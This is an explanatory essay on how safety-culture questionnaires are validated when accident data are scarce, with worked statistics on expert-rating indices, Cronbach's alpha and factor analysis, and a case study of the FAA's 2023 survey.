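# Validating safety-culture surveys without accident data

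## What safety-culture surveys measure and why accident data are often missing

A safety-culture survey is a questionnaire in which an organisation's staff rate how their workplace treats safety, such as whether managers put it ahead of output or whether people feel able to report their own mistakes. Operators of nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and oil platforms use these surveys hoping to find weaknesses before an accident exposes them. Each survey produces a score for the organisation or for each unit within it. It is harder to judge how well the score indicates safety, because the obvious check is to compare scores with accidents, and the data for that comparison often don't exist.

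Business aviation, the flying of company aircraft, is a typical case. Broyhill (2014), in *Refreshing Metrics*, looked for a scientifically tested safety-culture survey that its operators could use, found none, and built one. In the second trial, 232 people at 18 operators filled it in. Most respondents agreed that the questions measured safety culture. A statistical model that sorted the questions into seven themes fitted the data, and answers were consistent within all but one theme. Broyhill concluded that safety culture is measurable. None of this evidence came from accident data, and the 18 operators probably had too few accidents to use.

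### From Chernobyl to the questionnaire

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. An advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it that year in its summary of the accident review, but did not settle its meaning. The idea was a little older. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) recall in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* that American investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had already found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management, not hardware.

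The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention their importance calls for, as "an overriding priority". The IAEA's advisory group expected every operator to reply that it already did all this. The group conceded that attitudes are intangible but argued that they produce tangible signs, and it appended a list of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself.

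Other definitions soon followed. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, tabulated sixteen from the early literature, and *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* puts the later total at more than 51. Much of the confusion concerns safety climate, a term many authors use interchangeably with safety culture. In more careful usage, safety culture is the lasting, shared values, assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation treats safety, while safety climate is how staff perceive the priority of safety at a given time.

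Guldenmund places safety climate and safety culture at different levels of a model by the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. The surface level consists of things an outsider can observe, such as documents and behaviour. Below it are the values that members profess, and at the core are basic assumptions that members hold so firmly they hardly notice them. Guldenmund equates climate with attitudes at the middle level and culture with the core. Research methods tend to follow the same division. According to *From concept to practice*, a paper on dentistry, researchers often study culture through interviews and focus groups, and climate through questionnaires. Most instruments sold or published as safety-culture surveys therefore measure climate, and whether climate is a good guide to the underlying culture is disputed.

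### What a typical survey looks like

An instrument is a fixed set of questions with scoring rules. Each question or statement in it is an item, and the unobservable quality the instrument should measure is a construct. To build an instrument, according to Guldenmund, researchers usually choose an area of interest, search the literature for its important aspects, write questions about each aspect, try the questions on a small group, send the questionnaire to the target workforce, and then analyse which answers go together. Many start this process from scratch, so instruments differ a good deal. *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (da Silva, Bornia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found instruments with between 7 and 81 items. An older questionnaire for a British nuclear site had 172.

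Most survey items are statements that respondents agree or disagree with. The survey by Morrow and colleagues includes "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Broyhill asked aviation staff whether "all personnel can report safety discrepancies without fear of negative repercussions". The Korean study *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* used a five-item short form of a Nordic questionnaire. One of the five items states that management ensures everyone receives the necessary information on safety.

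The full Nordic questionnaire, NOSACQ-50, has 50 statements under seven themes, such as management's commitment to safety and workers' trust in safety systems. Respondents rate each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (4). *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* gives one common scoring method, which averages the answers within each theme and then averages the seven theme scores. Themes have between six and nine statements, so answers in shorter themes count for more. Raising one answer by a point adds 1/42 of a point to a person's overall score in a six-statement theme, but only 1/63 in a nine-statement theme. Someone has to decide whether this unequal weighting is acceptable, and few readers of the final score will know about that decision.

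Researchers then average the workers' scores to get a score for the whole site. Morrow and colleagues surveyed workers at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating, with about 46 respondents at each. Workers rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Because workers generally rated their plants favourably, researchers have to rely on differences between site averages.

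### Reliability, validity and correlation

Suppose someone uses a bathroom scale to measure people's height. The scale is reliable, since anyone who steps on it twice gets the same number, but it has little validity as a measure of height because it measures weight. Taller people tend to be heavier, so the number gives some indication of height. Finding out how closely the two are related requires measuring height directly, because weighing people again only provides more data about weight.

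Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is whether it measures what its users take it to measure. A survey can be reliable without being valid. If staff who like their managers agree with every favourable statement about them, the answers will be consistent and the averages stable, but the survey may be measuring goodwill rather than safety culture. One way to test validity is to compare the scores with a criterion, an outcome outside the survey such as accidents. A survey has criterion validity if its scores agree with the criterion or predict it.

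Researchers usually express that agreement as a correlation. This is a number between −1 and +1, written *r*, for how closely two quantities follow a straight line. At +1 they rise together exactly, at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Take four imaginary sites with survey scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7, and with 4, 6, 2 and 4 minor events in a year. The calculation starts from how far each site lies from the average:

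- The average score is 5.5, so the sites lie −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 away from it.
- The average number of events is 4, so the sites lie 0, 2, −2 and 0 away from it.
- Multiplying the two distances for each site and adding the results gives −2.
- The squared distances add up to 5 for the scores and 8 for the events.
- The correlation is −2 divided by the square root of 5 × 8, which is about −0.32.

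The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, here a tenth. Real figures are often about this size. Morrow and colleagues found a correlation of −0.37 between a site's survey score and its number of unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year, so the two shared about 14 per cent of their variation.

Correlations between the answers in a safety survey do not show why the answers are related. Guldenmund cites two survey researchers, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who found that people's opinions of economic policy correlated with their opinions of a law that did not exist. The only explanation they could offer was that respondents were expressing a general confidence in the government, or a lack of it.

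To test criterion validity, researchers therefore need outcome data that are recorded independently of the survey, use one definition, cover a fair number of organisations or units, and vary between them. They also need to decide when to measure the outcomes relative to the survey. Morrow and colleagues ran their survey in 2010 and compared it with plant records from that year (concurrent validity) and from 2011 (predictive validity). The second comparison is more demanding, since an event cannot influence answers that staff gave before it happened. If no site has had an accident, neither comparison is possible, because every site's count equals the average of zero and the correlation calculation above divides by zero.

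### Four reasons why outcomes are missing

Some accidents are too rare to validate a survey against. Morrow and colleagues say this of nuclear power, where regulators instead watch smaller and more frequent events. If a severe accident struck each site once in a thousand years on average, 63 sites would have one about every sixteen years, and by then much of the workforce that answered the survey would have left. A single accident would also settle little, because the correlation between survey scores and accidents would depend entirely on the score of the site that had it. If that site scored two standard deviations below the average, the correlation across the 63 sites would be about −0.25, and if it scored equally far above, the correlation would be about +0.25.

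In a new industry, accidents may not have had time to happen. Companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models are in this position for the largest accidents people fear from their products. A short record without accidents is weak evidence of whether a company is safe. If accidents happen independently, a company whose true rate was three every five years would still have about a one in twenty chance of going five years without one. An old industry where accidents are rare can also have none on record, but its record covers decades of operation.

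Harm to patients is common in hospitals, but much of it is never recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department, compared hospitals' incident systems with harm events that the inspector general's staff had identified independently. Half of the events were missing from the hospitals' systems. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, the staff had identified 299 events in a national sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside bodies. According to a companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured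 events, and hospitals had reported 5.

Missing reports can distort comparisons between workplaces as well as lower incident counts. A hospital where staff feel safe to speak up will probably record more of its harm than one where they do not. It may therefore have both better survey scores and a higher incident count, so a valid survey could correlate with recorded events in the wrong direction. Complaints to a regulator are similarly ambiguous. Morrow and colleagues note that a sharp rise in complaints could mean that workers have lost confidence in the plant's own procedures or that they have become more willing to complain.

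Even complete records may be useless for comparing organisations. OPEN MINDS's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, a trade summary of the inspector general's findings, reports that staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm. Two hospitals whose patients fared identically could therefore report quite different numbers. Nuclear power largely avoids this problem because its regulator and an industry institute count events by common formulas, such as unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation and workplace injuries above a stated severity per 200,000 hours worked. Without an agreed definition and measure of exposure, a larger count may only mean that an organisation is larger or busier.

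### What survey makers use instead

Survey makers have turned to evidence that does not require accidents. To check face validity, they ask the people who will answer or use the items whether the items look suitable and make sense. To check content validity, they ask experts whether the items are relevant to the construct and cover all its parts. They calculate internal consistency, usually as Cronbach's alpha, to see how strongly answers to items on the same scale correlate. They use factor analysis to group items whose answers correlate, and compare the groups with the intended themes. Intraclass correlations show whether colleagues at one site answer more alike than people at different sites. To check construct validity, they test whether scores fit the predictions of safety-culture theory. They may also compare scores with a substitute for accident data, such as inspectors' ratings or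 minor events.

All 27 studies that da Silva and colleagues reviewed reported some index of internal consistency, but only a small proportion reported criterion or predictive validity. Guldenmund had made a similar complaint in a review first published in 2000, when most of the work had not gone beyond face validity.

Researchers disagree about how much such evidence proves. Some hold that expert judgement is enough to start with. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) takes a position close to this, and its survey for the US aviation regulator went into use before anyone could test it statistically. Others, including Broyhill, think that statistical analysis of the answers adds proof that the survey measures something real. Stricter critics accept neither as sufficient and say that a claim about safety holds only if the scores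 predict accidents. A more radical objection, based on Schein's model, is that questionnaires cannot capture culture at all. If an organisation's core assumptions are hidden even from its own members, asking them directly will not reveal those assumptions.

Other researchers try to validate the surveys with substitute measures. Morrow and colleagues, for example, compared each plant's survey score with eleven such measures, from inspection findings to water purity, on the theory that a weak safety culture should affect many of them well before it contributes to an accident.

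## The case for expert judgement: content and face validity

Experts can find some faults in a safety-culture survey before anyone answers it. Suppose a hospital gives its staff 40 statements about equipment, training and managers' support, but none about whether a nurse can admit a mistake without punishment. Someone who knows what a safety survey ought to cover could spot the omission in a few minutes of reading. Analysing the answers will not reveal it, because the survey collected no data on that topic. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, may even be higher without the topic, since answers to a narrower set of statements tend to agree more closely.

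In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) defines construct underrepresentation as a fault in which an assessment is too narrow to include important parts of the construct. Fitzpatrick (1983) gives a school example in *The Meaning of Content Validity*. If an algebra test includes textbook problems on linear algebra and logarithms but leaves out trigonometry, its total score is a weaker measure of a pupil's overall skill in algebra, however carefully the test is marked.

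Experts can find such gaps without any accident at the organisation that takes the survey, though much of their knowledge comes from accidents elsewhere. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report by a committee of American experts, lists five weaknesses of Japan's nuclear regulator before the 2011 Fukushima disaster: it was not independent of the industry, failed to act decisively on credible warnings, had too few staff, had too little technical competence, and was complacent. A regulator in another industry can check whether a survey has questions on each point without waiting for a disaster of its own.

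In 2022, safety staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, filled in the Organizational Culture Inventory, a widely used questionnaire that sorts workplace norms into constructive, passive and aggressive groups. It does not measure safety culture directly, and the National Academies committee thought that drawing conclusions about safety from it took "a considerable inferential leap". At the FAA's request, its makers had added 13 questions, but ten were about reporting safety concerns, which left three for flexibility and learning. Some staff also struggled to see what the survey had to do with their work, which is a failure of face validity. The FAA replaced the inventory for reasons like these, and the committee agreed with the decision, without either needing accident figures.

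### Drafting and testing the questions

The survey maker first has to define the construct and divide it into parts. For safety culture, these might include how leaders behave, how people report problems and how the organisation follows up the reports. Experts can only judge whether a question fits the construct if they have this definition.

The survey maker next gathers many more items than the survey needs, taking some from published instruments and writing others. A panel of experts, preferably people who did not write the items, then rates how well each one fits its part of the definition. The panel should also judge whether the items together represent the whole domain, as Fitzpatrick describes. The survey maker then cuts low-rated items and checks coverage again, since the cuts may have left a part of the definition with no items.

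Experts are often poor judges of how other people will read a question, so the last stage is to test the wording on future respondents. The simplest method is to ask them whether they understand each item. A better one is to interview them while they answer, asking them to think aloud as they read each statement and choose a reply. The interviewer notes where they hesitate or answer a different question from the one written, and may afterwards ask, for example, which managers they had in mind. The survey maker then rewrites the troublesome items and tests them on new people.

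The FAA's later survey borrowed the statement "Leaders place safety before production" from the Nordic questionnaire NOSACQ-50. The meaning is plain in a factory, but one aviation inspector might take "production" to mean issuing certificates on time, while another might decide that the statement has nothing to do with the job and tick the middle of the scale. Both might say they understand the words, but hearing them reason aloud would show the difference. Messick suggests asking people to think aloud during field trials, and considers direct study of how people reach their answers possibly the most illuminating evidence.

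Survey makers often skip much of this work. *Content Validation Guidelines* reports that researchers who develop questionnaires about organisations use content validation less often than other methods. In *Assessing reliability and validity of food safety culture assessment tools*, Nyarugwe and Jespersen (2024) reviewed the published evidence for five commercial tools and three academic ones. Face validation and pilot testing were the most common checks. Experts had evaluated all five commercial tools, but the developers of only one had quantified the experts' judgement of content. For one of the other four, expert evaluation was almost the only check with any evidence behind it.

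### Counting the experts' votes

The best-known way to put the judgement into numbers comes from a 1975 paper by the psychologist C. H. Lawshe. He was working on employment tests and, as Svihla and Gallup, in *Loss Aversion & Ownership Effect in Content Validation Procedures*, explain, wanted to measure how far a test overlapped with actual performance in the job. Each expert on a panel calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *n* of the *N* experts call it essential, its content validity ratio is

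(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

The ratio is −1 if no expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and +1 if all do. It gives the same information as the percentage of experts who said "essential", but its sign shows whether they were a majority.

Nurse researchers more often use the content validity index. Experts rate each item's relevance, usually on a four-point scale, and the item's index is the share of experts who give it one of the top two ratings. Averaging the item indices gives an index for the whole instrument.

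Some experts would approve an item even if they were all guessing, and the plain content validity index (CVI) doesn't correct for this. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) does so by converting the index into a modified kappa, a statistic that measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters reached. The researcher calculates the probability that exactly *n* of *N* experts would approve the item if each tossed a coin, subtracts it from the index, and divides the result by one minus that probability.

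Suppose ten experts rate an item and eight approve.

- The index is 8/10, or 0.80.
- The ratio is (8 − 5)/5, or 0.60.
- There are 45 ways to choose eight experts out of ten, and each pattern of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The chance of exactly eight approvals is therefore 45/1,024, about 0.044.
- The modified kappa is (0.80 − 0.044)/(1 − 0.044), or 0.79.

The item passes the usual minimum for the index, 0.78, but falls short of Lawshe's minimum ratio for a panel of ten, 0.62. The results differ because Lawshe's rule excludes any result that coin-tossing would equal or beat more than 5 per cent of the time. Eight or more heads in ten tosses come up in 56 cases out of 1,024, or 5.5 per cent.

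| Approvals out of ten | Index | Ratio | Modified kappa | Chance of at least this many by coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 62.3% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 37.7% |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 17.2% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 5.5% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1% |

In the top row, the modified kappa is 0.34 for a five-to-five split. Coin flips would produce that split on average, so a statistic that corrects for chance should be about zero. The value is too high because the formula subtracts the probability of one exact count instead of one half, the approval rate expected from coin flips. With one half in its place, eight approvals give (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60, which is Lawshe's ratio. Lawshe's ratio therefore already corrects for chance, and does so more severely than the kappa that researchers use for that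 purpose.

Lawshe published a table of minimums calculated by his colleague Lowell Schipper, but the paper did not explain the method, and both men have since died. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, tried to correct and extend the table. They used the bell curve to approximate coin-tossing and got much lower minimums. For ten experts, their minimum is 1.645/√10, or 0.52, where 1.645 is the point on the bell curve that cuts off the top 5 per cent, so an item with eight approvals passes.

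Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, found two errors by Wilson and colleagues. The first was leaving out an adjustment of half an expert, which the bell-curve approximation needs because the curve is smooth while approvals come in whole experts. With the adjustment, the minimum for ten experts is (1.645 × √10 + 1)/10, or 0.62, which matches Lawshe's value. The second was misreading a spreadsheet function, which made their exact counts one expert too low for every panel size. Ayre and Scally advise against using the 2012 table.

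They also calculated exact minimums. Ten experts need nine approvals, a ratio of 0.80. Lawshe's minimum of 0.62 has the same effect, because no panel of ten can produce a ratio between 0.60 and 0.80. Across panels of 5 to 40, his table leads to a different decision only at 13 experts, where ten approvals give a ratio of 0.538, just under his printed minimum of 0.54. Panels of five, six or seven have to be unanimous. Above that, the required number of approvals does not rise with every added expert. A panel of eleven also needs nine, so a survey maker with nine approvals out of ten could add an eleventh expert who rejects the item and still keep it.

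The item with eight approvals therefore passes on the index, the usual reading of the kappa and the 2012 table, but fails on Lawshe's table and the exact one. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the votes could either keep or drop the item. The exact rule would also usually reject an item that 80 per cent of all qualified experts would approve, because a random panel of ten would give it nine or more approvals only 38 per cent of the time. Under the looser rule of eight approvals, it would pass 68 per cent of the time. Ten people are too few to settle a borderline case, so it makes more sense to ask the dissenters what they disliked than to argue over the second decimal place.

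Comparing the two rules also assumes that the experts answered the same question. An expert may find a statement relevant without thinking it essential, so one panel could give an item an index of 1.00 and a ratio of 0.20.

None of these numbers can reveal the fault in the hospital survey at the start of this section, because experts rate only the items they are given. All 40 statements could have a perfect index even if the survey left out the reporting of mistakes. Finding that gap requires the less formal step of comparing the items with the definition to see which parts no item covers.

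### The FAA survey of 2023

The FAA's replacement survey shows how the whole procedure works in a real organisation, and how it can end without any statistical check. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), the first volume of the same National Academies study, reports that the FAA surveyed its safety staff in late 2019, after the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Congress then required the FAA to assess the safety culture of these staff every year until 2031. Worthington and colleagues, who work for the FAA's medical institute and one of its contractors, built the new survey in 2023 and published their account in July 2024.

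Their definition came from the IAEA's Harmonized Safety Culture Model, which describes ten traits of a good safety culture, such as a questioning attitude and an environment for raising concerns, and divides each into narrower attributes. The four researchers collected over 700 items from 13 existing instruments. Each sorted every item into a trait and ranked how closely it matched the attributes. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed. They dropped the many items that matched nothing well, which left about 300.

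A separate group of experts then judged content validity. All had doctorates in psychology or human factors and had led safety-culture studies. They rated how well each item measured its attribute on a scale from 0 to 100, and could propose new items or wording. Worthington and colleagues dropped every item with an average below 70, which left 146 items.

Representatives of the FAA's internal network on safety culture assessed face validity by rating, from 0 to 10, whether employees in their own work group could understand and answer each item. Items with an average rating below 7 were removed, which left 75.

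Both cut-offs are round numbers, and neither involves a comparison with chance. An average can also hide disagreement. If five experts rated an item 100, 100, 100, 50 and 0, it would stay in the survey even though one of them thought it worthless, but if all five rated it 60, it would be removed. Worthington and colleagues do not give the size of either group, so a reader cannot tell how much one expert's opinion affected the result.

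The list of items is public, though, so anyone can check its coverage. It assigns the 75 items to 43 attributes, with four to twelve items per trait, which is wide coverage for a survey of this length. But none of the four items under the attribute "Confidentiality is Possible" mentions confidentiality. They cover knowing about the reporting programmes, feeling comfortable reporting to a programme or a manager, and getting timely feedback. Two rounds of expert rating did not fix this gap, which a reader can find without any data.

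The FAA ran the survey from 12 October to 9 November 2023 and invited all 7,734 people who had worked in the safety organisation for at least a year. Of these, 2,983 began the survey and 2,879 gave usable responses, a rate of 37 per cent. The 2022 inventory had a response rate of 30 per cent, but the National Academies committee pointed out that surveys at the US nuclear regulator reach 70 per cent or more.

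Managers and staff representatives had wanted a survey that people could finish in ten minutes. Each respondent therefore saw only two randomly chosen statements for each trait, 20 in all, plus some questions about themselves and the survey. The median time was 7.6 minutes. This design ruled out statistical validation because most respondents had not answered most of the questions. Leader responsibility, for example, has 12 statements, or 66 possible pairs. Since each person saw only two of them, only about 44 of the 2,879 respondents would have answered any particular pair. A correlation calculated from 44 people is very imprecise, and the usual analyses of whether items belong together need a whole table of such correlations. Another reason, according to the National Academies committee, was that the FAA had developed the survey too quickly to test it extensively beforehand.

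The answers gave mixed evidence about face validity. The internal representatives had judged that staff could answer the items. But for some attributes, mainly those about how the organisation manages safety problems, more than 20 per cent of answers were neutral or more than 10 per cent were "don't know". Worthington and colleagues thought that the items might not apply to these respondents or that the respondents might be reluctant to answer truthfully. The difference matters because items that don't apply would be a fault in the survey, while reluctance might be a symptom of a poor safety culture. They suggested interviews and focus groups to find out which it was. Think-aloud interviews before the launch could have partly answered this, but they report none.

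Respondents also rated the survey itself on a five-point scale. They found it easy to use (4.33) and mostly agreed that it contained important items for assessing safety culture (3.68). They agreed least with the favourable statement that managers would make meaningful improvements based on the results (2.67).

The 2.67 may be too low. Another statement, that the survey was unnecessarily complex, has a published average of 1.09 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.02. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 1.09 allows a standard deviation of about 0.6 at most, so some answers must have been counted as less than 1. The most likely explanation is that "don't know" was counted as zero. If the same happened with the statement about managers, and one respondent in eight ticked "don't know", the average among people with an opinion was about 3.05, just above the midpoint. The 2.67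 would then reflect uncertainty more than distrust.

Either reading is a problem for the survey. People who doubt that anything will come of their answers have less reason to take part or to answer carefully, and nearly two thirds of those invited gave no usable response. Their doubts have some basis. In *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, a later study from the same laboratory, Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026) concluded that many efforts to change safety culture fail because they lack evidence-based strategies.

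### What a panel can miss

One objection to expert judgement is that experts tend to share a theory, which in the FAA's case was the IAEA model. Worthington and colleagues wrote 16 of the 75 items directly from the model and took another 15 from the IAEA's own questionnaire. The experts then rated all the items against the model's attributes. High ratings show that the items fit the model, but not whether the model is right about safety. Comparing the experts' agreement with chance doesn't answer this objection, because people with the same training will agree far more often than chance would predict, even when they are wrong.

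The FAA survey may have a blind spot of this kind. The IAEA model came out of the nuclear industry, and the experts applied it to a regulator. Regulators have their own weaknesses, and the first on the Fukushima list was a lack of independence from the industry. Only one of the 75 items, on whether final decision makers put safety ahead of competing demands, mentions pressure from industry. Each respondent saw two of the six items on decision-making, so only about a third would have seen that one. The National Academies committee discussed separate lists of safety-culture principles for regulators, one of which includes unwavering ethical standards, but the FAA's experts did not rate the items against those lists.

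Defenders of content validation can answer that this criticism is itself a judgement about content, since it requires only a published list of items and a list of known weaknesses, not accident data. A written definition lets outsiders see what is missing, and the survey maker can then add it. This is a good answer when someone already knows what is missing, but it doesn't help with a danger that no expert has yet recognised.

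A related worry is that survey makers pick their own experts, usually a handful and often from their own field. The first panel for the FAA survey was the four people who wrote the report. The second was independent of them but had much the same training. The National Academies committee was a real outside check, but it too judged the questions by comparing them with the IAEA's traits. More varied panels would help, and could include accident investigators, front-line staff and people who have reported a problem and suffered for it. Survey makers could also publish the size of the panel and the spread of its ratings along with the averages. None of this would be expensive. A high rating would be more impressive if the panel included known critics of the theory.

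The most basic objection is that experts rate the questions, but users rely on the scores. Messick wrote that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test, because scores depend on the people who answer and their circumstances as well as on the items. Two airlines could use the same 75 items, but staff at one might trust the promise of confidentiality while staff at the other believe that their managers will read the answers. The expert ratings would be identical for both, yet a high score would mean something different at each. Messick calls score differences that come from something other than the construct "construct-irrelevant variance", and reading the questions does little to detect them.

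Fitzpatrick reports similar doubts from Robert Guion, an expert on employment tests. Guion held that such a test has content validity only if its tasks resemble the job and its scoring resembles the way employers judge the work. He also warned that irrelevant influences might affect performance, and that only a study of the performance could detect them. A typing test for typists comes close to his standard because it is a sample of the work. Ticking "agree" beside a statement about safety is instead a report about the workplace, and that report may be mistaken or insincere. Expert judgement of content is therefore weaker evidence for a safety survey than for the school and job tests for which researchers developed it.

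Fitzpatrick concluded that "content validity" is a misleading name, and preferred "content representativeness" for what expert judgement of the items establishes. She reported that specialists disagreed so much that the developer of a reading test might hear from one authority that content evidence was enough, from another that it was necessary but not sufficient, and from a third that it was not validity at all. She still thought the judgement had some value. If the words in a spelling test represent the words that pupils have studied, that supports interpreting the scores as a measure of spelling, though she advised confirming the inference with data.

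Messick's position also leaves some room for surveys without accident data. He accepted that researchers sometimes cannot usefully compare scores with outcomes, because samples are small, outcome records are unreliable or scores hardly vary. They can then put more weight on other evidence, he wrote, if they make a compelling argument that it justifies how they use the scores. Relevant and representative content is one part of such an argument, and think-aloud interviews add evidence about how people arrive at their answers.

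The most defensible reply is that missing content is a good reason to reject or repair a survey, whatever its other merits, while good content is a reason to keep testing it. The FAA has done such testing on another instrument, a safety-culture survey for aircraft maintenance. It collected answers from 987 people in five organisations and reported initial evidence of both content and criterion validity. For the FAA's survey of its own staff, Worthington and colleagues strongly recommended that everyone answer all the questions next time, so that researchers could test whether the items in each trait belong together. The FAA's *2024 AVS Safety Culture Assessment DMP* (2025), the data plan for the following assessment, records answers from fewer than 3,000 participants. The FAA is withholding those data from the public to protect respondents, so outside researchers cannot run the tests themselves.

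## The case for internal statistics: consistency, structure and agreement

The main attraction of internal statistics is that researchers can calculate them from the survey answers alone. When every respondent answers every statement, a survey maker can check whether the statements belong together as soon as the answers arrive, without waiting for an accident, an inspection or a second year of data. The FAA could not run this check on its 2023 survey because too few people had answered any given pair of statements.

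Internal statistics show whether answers follow the patterns expected if a survey works. If six statements concern whether staff feel able to report mistakes, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the other five. If the survey maker intended nine themes, the answers should fall into about nine clusters. And if safety culture belongs to organisations, colleagues at one plant should answer more like each other than like people at another plant. The answers may not meet these expectations, and experts reading the items would probably not notice.

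Internal statistics can also show the highest correlation with accidents that a survey could achieve, before any accident data exist. In standard test theory, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Reliability is the share of the score's variation that reflects real differences rather than random error. A survey with a reliability of 0.30 therefore cannot correlate with accidents above about 0.55, however many years of accident data are collected.

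### Cronbach's alpha

The textbook way to measure reliability is to give people two equivalent versions of a survey and correlate their scores. Few workforces would put up with that, so researchers estimate the result from one sitting, usually with Cronbach's alpha. Sijtsma (2009) recounts in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* that Louis Guttman had derived the formula by 1945, six years before Lee Cronbach's paper made it famous. For *k* items whose answers correlate at *r* on average, standardised alpha is

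*k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*).

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.3, that is 3 divided by 3.7, or 0.81. With 60 items and the same average correlation, it is 18 divided by 18.7, or 0.96. The longer survey gets the higher figure because random slips in single answers tend to cancel out in a total. (The unstandardised version, which most papers report, uses covariances instead of correlations and comes out a little lower if answers to some items vary much more than answers to others.)

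| Average correlation between items | 3 items | 10 items | 60 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Researchers usually accept an alpha of 0.70 or more, but that threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the number of items. A three-item scale needs an average correlation between items of about 0.44 to reach it. A 60-item scale exceeds it easily with an average correlation of 0.1, although two items then typically share only 1 per cent of their variation. Cortina (1993) complained in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* that applied psychologists were quoting the 0.70 rule without considering the length of the scale, and many still do.

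Alpha is most useful for catching mistakes. Most surveys mix favourable and unfavourable statements, and the analyst has to reverse the scores on the unfavourable ones before adding up. If the analyst forgets, some items correlate negatively with the rest, and alpha drops sharply or even falls below zero. A low alpha on a scale whose items should correlate is a reason to check them one by one.

### High alphas from poor surveys

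If a survey maker writes ten versions of one statement, such as "my manager cares about safety" and "safety matters to my manager", the answers might correlate at 0.8, which gives an alpha of 0.98. Ten statements about leadership, reporting, training and staffing might correlate at 0.3, which gives an alpha of 0.81. The first survey has a higher alpha but covers far less. A survey maker who keeps deleting whichever item lowers alpha will gradually narrow the survey in the same way. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, advises suspicion of any alpha above 0.90 for this reason.

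Alpha does not change, either, if everyone inflates every answer by one point. The calculation starts from how far each answer lies from the average for that item. Add a point to every answer and the average rises by a point too, so the distances stay the same. A workforce that honestly averages 3.2 out of 5 and the same workforce pretending to average 4.2 would have identical alphas. (In practice people who had already ticked 5 have no room to inflate, which alters the figure somewhat.)

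Alpha can rise when employees flatter the company to different degrees, even though their answers become less honest. Suppose ten items correlate at 0.30, and each person adds the same amount to all ten of their answers, with some people adding a lot and others nothing. If the variance of that amount across people is half the variance of a typical answer, the average correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.53 and alpha from 0.81 to 0.92.

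A third weakness is that a high alpha does not prove that a scale measures one thing. Researchers often take it as proof, which Sijtsma calls a misinterpretation. Cortina demonstrates the problem with two sets of four items. In the first set, every pair of items correlates at 0.30. In the second, the first two items correlate at 0.70, as do the last two, and every other correlation is 0.10. Both sets have an average correlation of 0.30 and therefore an alpha of 0.63, but only the first looks like a single scale.

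Cortina also describes a simulation by Green, Lissitz and Mulaik (1977) in which each of ten items drew on two of five unrelated factors. A third of the correlations between items were zero, yet alpha was 0.81, the same as for ten items that all measure one thing and correlate at 0.3. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) explain why in *Part II*, a follow-up to the 2009 paper. Alpha depends on the average covariance between items, while the number of dimensions depends on how the covariances are distributed around that average.

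### Factor analysis and omega

Factor analysis uses the whole table of correlations. The researcher assumes that each answer depends partly on one or more hidden factors and partly on something specific to that item. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If two items depend on the same single factor, and the researcher has standardized the answers, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, should correlate at 0.56.

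Factor analysis can distinguish Cortina's two sets. Loadings of 0.55 on one factor reproduce all the correlations of 0.30 in the uniform set. No single factor can reproduce the other set, because it would have to account for correlations of both 0.70 and 0.10 between items that are equally central. Two factors that correlate at 0.14 reproduce it exactly.

In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher estimates from the data how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the factors first and then measures how well they fit the data. Confirmatory analysis is the tougher test, particularly on new data, because the survey maker has predicted the structure in advance.

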